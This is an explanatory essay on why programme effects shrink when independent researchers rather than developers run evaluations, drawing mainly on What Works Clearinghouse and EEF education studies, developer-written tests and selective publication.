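# Why effects shrink when someone other than the developer runs the evaluation

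## How an effect is measured and what makes it smaller

In research on whether programmes work, a developer effect is the tendency of a programme's makers to find larger benefits in their own studies than outsiders find in theirs. One of the cleaner measurements comes from education. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues examined evaluations in the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of research on school programmes. They found that developer studies reported effects about 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies of the same programme. Criminologists have argued about a similar gap in crime prevention, and the question also arises for drugs, psychotherapy, government "nudges", software and, more recently, AI models, which their developers test for dangerous behaviour before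 release.

A study counts as a developer study if the programme's makers or sellers ran it or paid someone else to run it. In an independent study, they did neither.

Some of the 1.7 may come from developers exaggerating, but two honest teams can also easily get different answers from the same programme, because the "effect" in these studies is a fraction with several parts that can vary. Most of the arguments about developer effects are about which part of the fraction changed.

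### From a ratio to a percentage

Shrinkage is the share of the developer's effect that disappears in the independent study:

shrinkage = 1 − (independent effect / developer effect)

*The Assessment of Replication Success Based on Relative Effect Size* (2020) also divides the later study's estimate by the original one. If the developer's effect is 1.7 times the independent effect, the shrinkage is 1 − 1/1.7, or about 41%.

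If a developer's study finds an effect 70% larger than an independent study does, the independent effect is 41% smaller than the developer's. Suppose the independent study finds an effect of 0.20 and the developer's study finds 0.34. The difference, 0.14, is 70% of 0.20 but only 41% of 0.34. A reader who took 70% off the developer's figure would get about 0.10, half of what the independent study found. A 70% shrinkage would require the developer's effect to be more than three times the independent one. If the developer's effect is twice as large, the shrinkage is 50%.

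Shrinkage can go above 100%, which happens when the independent study finds that the programme did harm, and below zero, when the independent study finds the larger benefit. It also behaves badly when the original effect is tiny. A fall from 0.05 to 0.02 is a shrinkage of 60%, and a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is one of 20%, although the second fall is more than three times as big in absolute terms. It helps to have the two effects themselves alongside the percentage. ("Shrinkage estimation" in statistics is something else: a technique that deliberately pulls noisy estimates towards zero or towards a common average.)

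### The parts of an effect size

A gain of five points means nothing until one knows the test. Researchers therefore divide the gain by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average; when scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the mean. The result is the effect size:

d = (treated mean − comparison mean) / SD

The comparison group consists of the people who do not get the programme. They usually get something else instead, and that is an important part of the comparison. In a reading trial, for example, the comparison pupils usually have reading lessons too.

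The What Works Clearinghouse (2022) works through an illustrative case in its handbook for reviewers. Thirty-nine pupils who had a reading programme average 59.12 on a test, and 41 who did not average 54.34. The difference is 4.78 points, the SD within the groups is 11.94, and the effect size comes to 0.40. That is enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 66th. (Strictly, the Clearinghouse computes a variant called Hedges' g, which multiplies d by a correction for small samples. With 80 pupils the correction is 0.99, so the difference hardly shows.)

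In the handbook's example, the researchers then adjust for how well the pupils read beforehand, which reduces the difference to 3.59 points and the effect size to 0.30. The effect is now a quarter smaller, even though the pupils, test and study are the same. Both figures are legitimate in a well-run randomised trial, but the Clearinghouse prefers the adjusted one because it is usually more precise.

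Suppose a programme's developer runs one trial and someone else runs a second. In the developer's trial, the treated pupils average 60, the comparison pupils average 55, and the SD is 12.5, which gives an effect size of 0.40. In the second trial, each of these three numbers shifts a little. The table shows each change separately.

| | Treated mean | Comparison mean | SD | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
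| Developer's trial | 60 | 55 | 12.5 | 0.40 |
| Treated pupils score a point lower | 59 | 55 | 12.5 | 0.32 |
| Comparison pupils also score a point higher | 59 | 56 | 12.5 | 0.24 |
| Scores also spread more widely | 59 | 56 | 15 | 0.20 |

The effect has halved without any cheating, and each change has an ordinary explanation. The treated pupils may score lower because their teachers learned the programme from a manual, while the developer's teachers learned it from its inventor. The later teachers may therefore have delivered it with less fidelity, meaning they followed the design less closely. The comparison pupils may score higher because their schools have since bought a similar programme, in which case the original programme works as well as before but is being compared with a better alternative. The scores may spread more widely because the later trial covered a whole district, while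 the developer recruited a few similar schools.

How many points of effect size each change removes depends on which change is applied first. In the table, the wider spread comes second and lowers the effect by only 0.04. If it came first, it would lower the effect from 0.40 to 0.33, nearly twice as much. Proportional reductions don't depend on the order. The raw gain fell by 40%, from five points to three, and the wider spread reduced the remaining effect by a sixth.

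The SD is the easiest of the three to overlook. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, examined 197 studies of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries and concluded that standardised effects reflect the test, the sample and the choice of SD as much as real learning. Kraft (2020) proposed benchmarks for judging whether an effect in education is large, but only for causal studies with standardised achievement tests as the outcome.

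A real research programme produced a result like the invented example without any change of evaluator. *Design-Based Approaches to Causal Replication Studies* (Wong, Anglin and Steiner, 2021) describes a series of trials of coaching for trainee teachers. The trainees practised in a simulated classroom, then either had a session with an experienced educator or reflected on their own, and then practised again. Coaching produced large gains, which held up in a second cohort and on a different teaching task. The gains were smaller among undergraduates who were interested in teaching but had not yet enrolled in the training. The team attributes this to the participants' backgrounds. If an outside group had run the trial with the undergraduates, the drop would have looked like a developer effect.

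### The outcome test and the missing studies

The formula does not account for the choice of test, and a second study may well use a different one. If a programme teaches forty particular words and the test asks about those words, the treated pupils will do very well. On a general vocabulary test, the same pupils may score barely higher than untreated pupils. The Clearinghouse rejects tests that it considers "overaligned" with a programme in this way, since they give one group an unfair advantage. Cheung and Slavin's study of 645 evaluations, reported in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones.

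Two studies can also differ in whom they count. One may report the average effect on all pupils whose school offered the programme, and another the effect on only those who took part. If 80% take part and gain 0.40 each, and the rest gain nothing, the average across everyone offered the programme is 0.32. Both numbers are correct, but comparing them makes the effect look 20% smaller when the programme worked equally well in both studies.

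The remaining cause is selective publication, which can make developers' effects look larger even when the trials themselves don't differ. Wolf and colleagues point out that a government or foundation that funds a study will usually expect a report even if the results are bad, whereas a company can choose not to release one. They found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing findings more often than independent researchers do. When estimates are published because they are large, the published average overstates the true effect (selection inflation, also called the winner's curse), even if every published trial was sound.

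### Chance, and how studies guard against it

Random assignment means that a lottery decides who gets the programme. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, both in what researchers measured and in what they did not, such as ambition or a quiet place to do homework. But if weaker pupils drop out of one group and not the other, the lottery no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

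Without a lottery, researchers have a non-equivalent comparison group, which may differ from the treated group before the programme begins, for example because only the treated schools volunteered. The Clearinghouse requires researchers to check that the groups had similar scores beforehand and to adjust for any differences they find. It still gives such studies at most its second-highest rating, because groups with similar test scores may differ in other ways.

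Even with perfect random assignment, chance affects the estimated effect, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain that makes the estimate. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true effect. In practice, the interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. In the Clearinghouse's example, the effect is 0.40 and the standard error is 0.22, so the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.83. Because the interval includes zero, researchers would call the result not statistically significant.

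Comparing a developer's trial with an independent one is difficult when both are small. Suppose each trial has 80 pupils, and the estimated effects are 0.40 and 0.20. The difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.31, which is larger than the difference itself, so the halving is weak evidence that the true effects differ. Each trial would need roughly 770 pupils for a difference of 0.20 to just reach statistical significance. If the researchers assigned whole classes of ten rather than individual children, each trial would need more than 2,000 pupils under the Clearinghouse's usual assumptions about how alike classmates are.

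The opposite mistake is to count an effect as replicated when most of it has disappeared. The standard check on a repeated study is whether the new result is statistically significant, and a big enough trial can pass it with an effect of 0.05 where the original reported 0.40, a loss of seven eighths. *The Assessment of Replication Success Based on Relative Effect Size* proposes a stricter test that penalises a second estimate for being small relative to the first.

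Single pairs of trials are so noisy that most of the evidence on developer effects comes from meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of estimates from many studies. More precise studies get more weight, commonly in proportion to one over the square of the standard error. If one trial has an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.22, and another has an effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, the plain average is 0.30 but the weighted average is 0.23, because the more precise trial gets nearly five times as much weight. Meta-analysts can also test whether a feature of the studies, such as who paid for them, predicts the size of the effect after adjusting for other features. They cannot include results that researchers never reported, but they can look for signs that such results exist.

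### Three ways to measure a developer gap

Wong and colleagues list the conditions two studies must meet before their results should be expected to agree. Both must deliver the same programme in the same way, compare it with the same alternative, and measure the same outcome with the same instrument at the same point. Their participants and settings must be alike in any respect that changes the effect. Both must estimate the same quantity, such as the effect on everyone offered the programme or only on those who took part. Each study must also have a sound design, an unbiased analysis and a correct report. If the studies differ in several of these ways at once, researchers can't tell which difference caused a disagreement, so Wong and colleagues advise varying only one or two things at a time.

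By that standard, the weakest evidence comes from comparing the average effect in developer studies with the average in independent studies of different programmes. One-to-one tutoring tends to produce bigger gains than a whole-class curriculum, and younger children tend to gain more than older ones, as *The Hechinger Report's The dark side of education research* notes in its account of an early draft of Wolf's work. If developers mostly tested tutoring and independent researchers mostly tested curricula, a gap would appear even if everyone were scrupulous. Statistical adjustment helps only with the differences that researchers recorded.

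Comparing studies of the same programme is more reliable, and the 1.7 figure comes from a comparison of this kind. It rules out the explanation that developers simply had better programmes to test, but not the other explanations. The independent study may have come years later, in different schools, with a different test and less help for the teachers. The programmes compared may also not be typical, since each must have had both a developer's study and an independent one, and repeat studies are fairly rare in education.

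The most convincing design would keep the programme and protocol the same and change only the evaluator. Researchers would settle the schools, training, test, date and analysis in advance, then randomly assign each site to the developer or an outside evaluator. Any difference in effect too large to be due to chance would then have to come from who ran the evaluation.

*Implementer Desirability Bias in Program Evaluation* describes a field experiment on a pilot scheme of advice to farmers, which had driven them away from the crops it was meant to promote. During the final round of data collection, the researchers drew some participants' attention to the evaluation, without changing who ran it. Those farmers changed what they bought and how they planted, enough to cancel the scheme's negative effect. They were apparently willing to bear real costs to make the organisation behind it look good.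 An organisation with close local ties could benefit from that kind of loyalty without doing anything improper, while an outside team repeating the scheme elsewhere might not.

Still, a shared protocol narrows what a comparison can show. If the protocol specifies the outcome test, the developer can no longer choose a flattering one, and that choice may account for much of the gap in ordinary studies. Finding no gap under a shared protocol would therefore suggest that developers conduct evaluations fairly when someone else sets the protocol, but it would be weak evidence about the studies they design themselves. Adjusted comparisons have the same problem, because a meta-analyst who controls for the type of test also removes whatever advantage developers gained by writing it.

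## School programmes in the What Works Clearinghouse

The US Department of Education launched the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to help schools decide which programmes to buy. Its reviewers collect studies that compare pupils who got a programme with pupils who didn't, exclude studies with serious flaws, and summarise the rest. A programme with good enough results gets a rating of "positive" or "potentially positive" effects and an estimate of how far it would raise an average pupil's rank.

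A good rating can bring in money. Low-achieving schools with disadvantaged children that take federal school improvement funds must choose programmes that have shown positive effects in rigorous tests, according to The Hechinger Report. Investing in Innovation, a federal grant scheme, required applicants for its largest grants to have the Clearinghouse's validation, according to Pogrow, who himself developed a programme called Higher Order Thinking Skills. A good rating can also help advertise a programme. The website of Project CRISS, which trains teachers to improve pupils' reading, cited a Clearinghouse report as evidence that the programme was "research-validated". Straight Talk on Evidence, which publishes critiques of official evidence reviews, argues that the Clearinghouse should not have given CRISS a favourable rating, because the larger and better of its two trials found no effect.

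Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to want a favourable study in the Clearinghouse, and schools can't always tell which studies a developer paid for. When Rebecca Wolf of Johns Hopkins University sorted the studies by whether a developer was involved, she often had to contact the researchers to find out.

### How Wolf and colleagues measured the gap

The figure of 1.7 comes from Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*. A draft that Wolf presented at a conference in March 2019 covered about 170 reading and maths studies going back to 1984, all of which had already passed the Clearinghouse's review. Independent researchers had carried out 96 of them, and the other 73 had some connection with the people who made or sold the programme.

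Wolf counted a study as a developer study if a programme's inventors, distributors or employees did the work or paid for it. A university team's study under contract to a publisher therefore counted, even if nobody from the publisher ever saw the data. This rule makes sense if the concern is that clients can influence or suppress research they pay for. But it groups inventors who analyse their own results with professional evaluators who have a commercial client, and the category's average can't show whether one group is worse than the other. If Wolf missed a developer's funding of a study, that study would have been counted as independent, which would make the measured gap too small.

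In the draft, Wolf adjusted for several features that tend to go with large effects, including programme type, pupils' age and the number of pupils in the study. Effects in developers' studies were still 70% larger on average. Among the 18 programmes that had both developer and independent studies, the developers' effects were 80% larger.

The 1.7 in Wolf and colleagues' summary of the published article is the ratio within the same programme, after controls for features of the study and the programme. It corresponds to the draft's 80% figure, not the 70% figure it resembles. The revision changed the shrinkage only slightly, from 44% in the draft to 41% in the final version.

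A gap this large can lead a school to choose the wrong programme. Suppose a developer reports an effect of 0.17 for one reading programme, and an independent team reports 0.12 for another. If the usual ratio applies, an independent study of the first programme would find about 0.10, so the programme with the smaller published effect is probably the better choice. Simpson (2022) argues more generally that a larger effect size is good evidence of a better programme only when everything else about the two studies is equal. That includes who paid for them.

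Wolf and colleagues reject the idea that developers simply have better programmes, and the figures fit their view. If better programmes explained the gap between developers' and independent evaluations, it should have shrunk a lot when comparing evaluations of the same programme, but it rose from 70% to 80%. The increase itself means little because that comparison covers only 18 programmes.

The order of the studies is harder to account for. Jacob (2019) points out in *A Framework for Learning From Null Results* that researchers and developers are more likely to pay for a rigorous evaluation of a programme that already has some evidence behind it. One type of federal grant requires such evidence. A programme whose first study came out well is thus more likely to get a second. Some of the first result will have been luck, so the second effect would tend to be smaller even if the developer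 had run both studies. Comparing average effects within a programme can't separate this drop from bias, and I expect it accounts for some of the 41%.

Wolf asked the researchers at her talk whether the result surprised them, and they all said no. Earlier studies had given them some reason to expect it. In 2003, Borman and colleagues reported that whole-school reform programmes did better in evaluations run by developers than in those run by outsiders. In 2016, Munter and colleagues found a similar gap in a smaller set of maths studies from the Clearinghouse, and Wolf did her analysis partly to settle questions about theirs.

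One of Wolf's co-authors, Robert Slavin, was a developer. He chaired the Success for All Foundation, according to Education Next's *Robert Slavin*, and its school programme has a long presence in this literature. When he proposed changes to the Clearinghouse's methods, a letter in Education Week (2008) objected that they would probably raise the standing of his own programme. A paper arguing that developers' studies are inflated would not normally help a developer's product, although it could help one with many independent trials. Slavin was not among the researchers who found the gap in maths in 2016.

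### Missing studies and missing pupils

Wolf and colleagues consider selective reporting the most likely explanation, and they found some evidence for it. Wolf guesses that a developer is likely to "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away." A developer can also publish a study but leave out the outcomes that went badly.

Jacob cites a review of 77 sound randomised trials that two federal research offices had commissioned or funded, so the results could not be left unreported. Only seven, or 9%, produced positive effects. By contrast, only around half of the Clearinghouse's randomised trials of maths and literacy programmes found no effect. Jacob thinks the Clearinghouse probably has a substantial "file drawer problem", meaning that many unsuccessful studies never reached it, partly because developers prefer to publish their successes.

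The difference in success rates between the Clearinghouse and the federal trials exaggerates how many results went unpublished. Many of the federal trials tested programmes that people already doubted, in ordinary schools with ordinary support. The Clearinghouse also contains smaller trials of programmes that had looked promising, so it would probably have the higher success rate even if every result were published.

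Other explanations concern what happens within published studies. Developers often write their own tests, and Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, cite a median effect of 0.17 on narrow tests and 0.10 on broad ones. That ratio is also 1.7, so the choice of test alone could produce a gap as large as the one Wolf found.

Researchers can also change which pupils they count. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, told Wolf's conference audience about a study that dropped struggling pupils from the treated group when they failed to finish the programme, but kept weak readers and their low scores in the comparison group. Wolf found similar differences when she compared developer and independent studies, including a developer study that removed some pupils from the treated group after they had been randomly assigned to it.

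Excluding pupils from only the treated group can greatly inflate the measured effect. Suppose a programme does nothing and scores follow a bell curve. If the researchers drop the lowest-scoring tenth of the treated pupils and keep everyone in the comparison group, the treated average rises by about 0.20 SD, twice the median effect on a broad test. The researchers may think this is reasonable because a child who left halfway through didn't really get the programme, but the comparison group still includes children who would have left, and nobody knows which ones.

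### Could small studies and weak designs explain the gap?

Developers may report larger effects only because they run more small studies and more studies without random assignment. Such studies tend to report larger effects whoever runs them.

Cheung and Slavin (2016) combined 12 earlier reviews covering 645 evaluations. They found that effects were roughly twice as large in small studies as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished documents. Effects averaged 0.23 in quasi-experiments, which use a non-equivalent comparison group, and 0.16 in randomised experiments. Slavin and Cheung (2017) suggest in *Lessons Learned* that one reason for this difference is that teachers who take up a new programme may already be better teachers and may work for better principals.

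The difference in average effect size between quasi-experiments and randomised studies is too small to explain Wolf's result. Even if every developer study had been a quasi-experiment and every independent study randomised, a far more uneven split than is likely, the developers' effects would be only about 1.4 times as large on Cheung and Slavin's averages. Wolf found that they were 1.7 times as large within programmes.

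Sample size could explain more of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose large studies find an average effect of 0.10 and small ones 0.20. If one independent study in five is small, the independent average is 0.12. Developers would need an average of 0.204 to be 1.7 times higher, but would reach only 0.20 even if all their studies were small. Size and design together could produce the whole gap, however, so Wolf's statistical controls matter a great deal. In the draft, developers' effects remained larger within many subcategories of study, as one would expect if size and design explained only part of the gap.

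Like controlling for the type of test, controlling for sample size can hide part of the developer effect. This would happen if developers chose small trials because those are easier to support closely or abandon quietly.

Nobody has fully explained why small studies find larger effects. A 2018 paper by Neitzel and colleagues, listed in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, analysed all the reading and maths studies that the Clearinghouse had accepted. Effects fell as samples grew, even after the researchers controlled for research design, type of programme and type of test. The reasons may include unpublished failures and the intensive help that researchers can give a few classrooms but not a whole district. Neitzel and colleagues concluded that these and the other explanations they considered did not explain the full difference. Slavin and Smith (2009) studied 185 maths evaluations and found that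 sample size mattered much more than whether researchers had assigned the groups by lottery or matched them.

Project CRISS, the reading programme which its website calls "research-validated", had a much smaller measured effect when several of these features changed together. In an unpublished trial from 1994, researchers randomly assigned 12 classrooms with 231 pupils and measured reading comprehension after 18 weeks with a test they had written. The effect was 1.1 SD, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 86th. The federal government later paid for a trial in 38 schools with 2,338 pupils, which used an independent standardised test and lasted a full school year. In that trial, the comparison pupils scored marginally higher than those in the programme, but the difference was not significant.

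CRISS's developer trained and supported the teachers in the federal trial, so it's hard to attribute the collapse in the programme's effect to outsiders who didn't understand it. CRISS may still have been harder to deliver well in dozens of schools than in the six treated classrooms of the first trial. The sample, the test and the length of the study also changed, so the two trials can't show which change mattered most.

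The Clearinghouse averaged the two trials' effects with equal weight and reported that CRISS would move a typical pupil up by 20 percentile places. If its reviewers had weighted the trials by number of pupils and treated the second result as zero, the average effect would have been about 0.10, or four percentile places. Straight Talk on Evidence found the same problem in the Clearinghouse's rating of Odyssey Math, a programme that also failed in a large federal trial after a preliminary study had favoured it. A rating produced this way can stay positive because of one small, favourable study, even when a much better study contradicts it.

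### England's independent evaluators

In England, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) gives independent evaluators much of the control that developers would otherwise have. The EEF, a charity, has funded more than 150 trials of school programmes, at around £500,000 each. Universities, schools and other organisations apply with a programme and some evidence that it works. If the EEF accepts the proposal, it appoints independent evaluators, who randomly assign the participants and analyse the data. The evaluators register their outcome measures and analyses in advance and avoid tests too closely aligned with the programme. The EEF publishes the result whatever it is.

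Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, collected 82 of these trials and 59 from the National Center for Education Evaluation (NCEE), a US federal body with similar rules. American officials choose the programmes that the NCEE tests, whereas the EEF relies on applicants. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

| | EEF (England) | NCEE (US) |
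|---|---|---|
| Trials | 82 | 59 |
| Pupils | 790,279 | 431,745 |
| Average effect | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) |
| Average weighted by precision | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) |
| Median effect | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Trials with an effect significantly above zero | 18% | 29% |
| Average width of a trial's confidence interval | 0.34 | 0.23 |

(The 29% is well above the 9% that Jacob cites for federal trials, but the two reviews cover different sets of trials.)

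These effects are tiny by the usual standards of education research. Reviews tend to put the typical effect between 0.25 and 0.50, and a very large synthesis by the education researcher John Hattie put it at 0.40. An effect of 0.06 is 85% smaller than Hattie's figure.

Developer involvement can't explain all of that difference. Even if every study behind the 0.40 had been a developer study, dividing by 1.7 would only reduce it to about 0.24. The EEF and NCEE trials also used random assignment, broad tests, large and varied samples of pupils, and comparison groups that were getting other teaching. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis point out that each of these features tends to make effects smaller. The programmes also differed from those in the wider literature, so the 85% doesn't measure how much any particular programme's effect shrinks when an outsider tests it.

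The average effect in the EEF trials is 0.06, but it falls to 0.03 when the more precise trials, which are usually the larger ones, get more weight. Part of the difference comes from a single trial with an effect of 0.74, without which the unweighted average would be about 0.05. Smaller trials therefore seem to find somewhat larger effects even when a funder publishes everything, which suggests that unpublished failures can't be the only reason small studies report larger effects.

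An effect can also disappear between two independent trials. The EEF tested a reading programme called Switch-on twice. In Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's ranking of the 82 trials by effect size, the first Switch-on trial comes ninth and the second comes 54th, among those that found no benefit. The second was what the EEF calls an "effectiveness" trial, which is run under everyday conditions with less oversight from the developer. The EEF calls a trial under favourable conditions an "efficacy" trial. If the developer had reported the first result and an independent evaluator the second, the drop would have looked like a typical developer effect.

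Across all the EEF's results, the average effect size was 0.05 in efficacy trials and 0.01 in effectiveness trials. This difference might mean that programmes work better when their developers are closely involved, even if someone else runs the evaluation, but the evidence is weak. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis tested seven features of the EEF trials, including school subject and cost, and only the type of trial was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If none of the seven mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one would appear significant.

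They offer three possible reasons for the small averages and don't claim to know which is right. The research that inspired the programmes may have been unreliable, the programmes may have been badly designed or delivered, or they may work in ways that the trials were not sensitive enough to detect. For example, one EEF trial paid pupils in the hope of increasing their motivation, and its main outcome was their scores in a national examination. The payments could have made pupils more motivated without changing their grades enough to be detected.

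The trials were independent, but most were individually imprecise. The average effect across all 82 is estimated fairly precisely, but the typical EEF trial had a confidence interval extending 0.17 either side of its estimate, nearly three times the average effect. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which compared how well the data fit a hypothesis of no effect and a hypothesis of a modest positive effect. The results favoured no effect in 40% of the EEF trials and a positive effect in 20%. The remaining 40% were inconclusive.

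Larger trials would help, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.04 would take nearly 20,000 pupils, even if researchers could assign each child separately. Sims and colleagues extended the analysis to 119 EEF trials published up to 2025 and found no appreciable improvement in precision. They now argue that such trials are better suited to testing theories about how children learn than to helping schools decide what to buy.

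Some programmes still show a respectable effect in an independent trial. Embedding Formative Assessment, which helps teachers check what pupils have understood during a lesson and adjust their teaching, had an estimated effect of 0.10 in its EEF trial. That is a good result for a broad measure of achievement, and more than twice the precision-weighted average of about 0.04 for the English and American trials together. But a trial of median precision has a confidence interval 0.24 wide, so researchers can't confidently distinguish an effect below 0.12 from zero. Around 0.10, that interval would run from −0.02 to 0.22, so if a developer had claimed an effect of 0.17, such a trial could not have shown whether the claim was inflated.

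## School tests written by the programme's developers

An organisation that evaluates its own programme often writes the test too, which makes the test a developer-made measure. The developers know what the lessons covered, so their questions tend to follow the lessons closely, while an outside publisher's test has to suit pupils from many different classrooms. This difference can lead to very different results in two studies of the same programme.

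### One programme, two vocabulary tests

Suppose a programme spends a few weeks teaching 20 words, and the pupils then take two tests. The developer's test covers those 20 words. The other test is general, and its publisher picked its 100 words at random from the 5,000 that children of this age might know.

On the developer's test, comparison pupils know 8 words, which they picked up elsewhere, and treated pupils know 12. The programme therefore raises a pupil's chance of knowing a taught word by 20 percentage points. But the general test includes only 0.4 taught words on average (100 × 20/5,000), so the average general score rises by 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08 of a point.

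| | The 20 taught words | The general test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison mean | 8 | 50 |
| Treated mean | 12 | 50.08 |
| SD | 4 | 15 |
| Effect size | 1.00 | 0.005 |

If the developer reported the result in the middle column and an independent team reported the one on the right, the reported effect would shrink by more than 99%. Both results are accurate, because the pupils did learn four words, but that is a tiny addition to a vocabulary of about 2,500.

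A more ambitious programme might also teach pupils to work out unfamiliar words from their prefixes. If that added another 1.5 points to the general score, the effect on the general test would be about 0.10, which is respectable. Pupils would do well on the 20-word test whether or not they had learned anything about prefixes, so a high score on it can't show which programme they had. (An AI model trained against its developer's own test raises the same doubt.)

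The effect size also depends on how difficult the words are. Suppose the developer picks rarer words, so that comparison pupils know only one of the 20 on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The same gain of four words now gives an effect size of 2.7. Teaching words that pupils don't already know is sensible, but it also makes the effect size much larger.

### Content that only one group was taught

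Slavin was an early critic of how the What Works Clearinghouse handled such tests. In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, a manuscript that became a journal article in 2011, Slavin and Madden (2009) argue that a test is unfair if it covers content that only the treated pupils were taught. They call such tests "treatment-inherent". In their example, pupils given Latin lessons gain 2.0 SD on a Latin test and nothing on an English vocabulary test. A reviewer studying ways to improve English vocabulary would not average the two results and report a gain of 1.0 SD.

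The Clearinghouse says it rejects "overaligned" tests, but Slavin and Madden found that it was averaging many treatment-inherent results with the rest. Its leaders had replied to earlier criticism that alignment is a matter of degree and that nobody can draw the line reliably. Slavin and Madden think the line is usually easy to draw, and they use the rules of the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, which excludes treatment-inherent tests. If only the treated group was taught a skill, every test of that skill is treatment-inherent, whoever wrote it. For example, a standardised algebra test is unfair to a class that hasn't started algebra. A developer's own test can be fair if both groups covered the same content and differed only in how they were taught it.

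By these rules, 17 of the maths and early reading studies that the Clearinghouse had accepted by February 2008 used at least one treatment-inherent test. In the seven maths studies, the average effect was 0.45 on those tests and −0.03 on the others. In the ten reading studies, the averages were 0.51 and 0.06. These averages count each test once. Counting each study once gives similar results, with averages of 0.43 and −0.06 in maths and 0.53 and 0.07 in reading.

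Seven of the 17 studies had only treatment-inherent tests, so only the other ten allow a comparison within the same study. Three of the five maths studies among those ten found a positive effect on the treatment-inherent test and a negative effect on the other. One trial of Connected Mathematics, for example, found an effect of 0.27 on a test that matched the curriculum and −0.20 on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a standardised test.

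In a trial of Daisy Quest, software that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words, some children used the software, some learned the same content from a teacher, and some used maths and drawing programs. On the same test, the Daisy Quest children were 0.85 SD ahead of those who used the maths and drawing programs and 0.46 SD behind those who had a teacher. The first result shows that children learn something from being taught, and the second suggests that a school with a competent teacher had no reason to buy the software.

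Slavin and Madden count that −0.46 as a fair result because both groups had been taught the content. Without it, their reading average on fair tests would be 0.17 instead of 0.06, still only a third of the 0.51 on treatment-inherent tests. They also sorted the tests themselves, using rules from a series of reviews that Slavin contributed to and that competed with the Clearinghouse. A sceptic might have sorted a few tests differently, but would have had to move many of them to close a gap of nearly half an SD.

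The Clearinghouse gave Saxon Math its top rating, "positive effects", based on a single randomised study that found an effect of 0.65 on a test keyed to the programme, although several other studies had found almost no effect on ordinary maths tests. Slavin and Madden warned that if such ratings became commercially important, developers would increasingly commission studies with treatment-inherent tests.

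### Who wrote the test

Wolf and Harbatkin (2023), in *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, asked a slightly different question about a much larger part of the Clearinghouse's archive: did the people who wrote the test have a possible stake in the programme? Their analysis covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to a summary by EdCentral. They divided the tests into four classes:

- broad independent tests, which cover achievement in a whole subject
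- narrow independent tests, which cover a particular part of one
- developer tests, which the programme's makers wrote
- researcher tests, which the study's authors wrote

HuffPost reports that Marta Pellegrini of the University of Florence found an average effect of 0.52 on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 on independent tests in the Clearinghouse's reading and maths studies. The raw average is 63% lower on the independent tests, but the two averages come from different programmes as well as different tests.

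Wolf and Harbatkin controlled for the quality of the studies and the characteristics of the programmes, and the gap remained. They concluded that better delivery, weaker research designs and differences in the programmes or pupils did not explain it. Their most persuasive evidence comes from studies that used both kinds of test, where the gap was between 0.24 and 0.32 SD. In each of these studies, the same teachers gave the same lessons to the same pupils, so neither fidelity nor the choice of schools can explain the gap. Selective reporting could still explain it, if researchers drop their own tests when those show no effect but have to report the official ones.

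They also found that independent and non-independent tests overlap only slightly in what they measure. This makes it harder to justify correcting a developer's result by dividing it by two or three. That correction would work if the developer's test measured the same skill and only inflated the effect. If the test mostly measures something else, a large effect on it is a poor guide to how a school's pupils will do on an independent test, even after the discount.

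Wolf and Harbatkin could not fully separate the effect of who wrote a test from the effect of how narrow it was. Studies often don't reproduce the researcher's or developer's test, so they could not tell how much of a subject it covered. Developers' tests may produce large effects simply because they cover very little. The gap they found also can't be added to the 1.7 that Wolf and colleagues found between developer and independent studies, because independent teams sometimes write their own tests and developers sometimes use standard ones.

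### Looking at individual questions

In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) tried to find out what makes effects larger on these tests. They used pupils' answers to each question, for 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials in education, whereas most meta-analyses use one average effect from each test.

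A test counted as independent if nobody had developed it specifically for the study, which left 19 independent outcomes and 35 "researcher developed" ones. The second group is much broader than developer-made tests, because it also includes tests written by evaluators with no stake in the programme and a few tests of unknown origin. The average effect was 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on researcher-developed ones.

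An item-specific effect is a programme's effect on a single question. If pupils have become better readers, they should improve by about the same amount on every question in a reading test. If they have learned a few particular facts, they will improve a lot on some questions and not at all on others. Two ten-question tests could both show an average effect of 0.30. If the effect is 0.30 on every question, the item-specific effects have an SD of zero. If it is 1.50 on two questions and zero on the other eight, the SD is 0.60. A new set of ten questions would probably show a similar gain in the first case, but might show none in the second.

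Gilbert and Soland found that effects varied more from question to question on researcher-developed tests, with an average SD of 0.20, compared with 0.10 on independent tests. Tests with more variation also had larger overall effects, with each additional 0.1 in that SD associated with an overall effect 0.05 SD larger. They suggest that researchers try to match their questions to the programme but can't predict which questions will match best, which produces a high average effect and a wide spread.

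On one first-grade vocabulary test, the average effect across 24 questions was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on one word, "settle", was more than 3 SD. If the overall effect is a simple average, that word alone would account for about a quarter of it. The researchers reported that the programme had not directly taught the word, so an unusually large effect on one question does not prove that anyone taught to the test. Gilbert and Soland also cite an analysis of 15 other trials. In one of them, removing a single question cut the effect by 40%.

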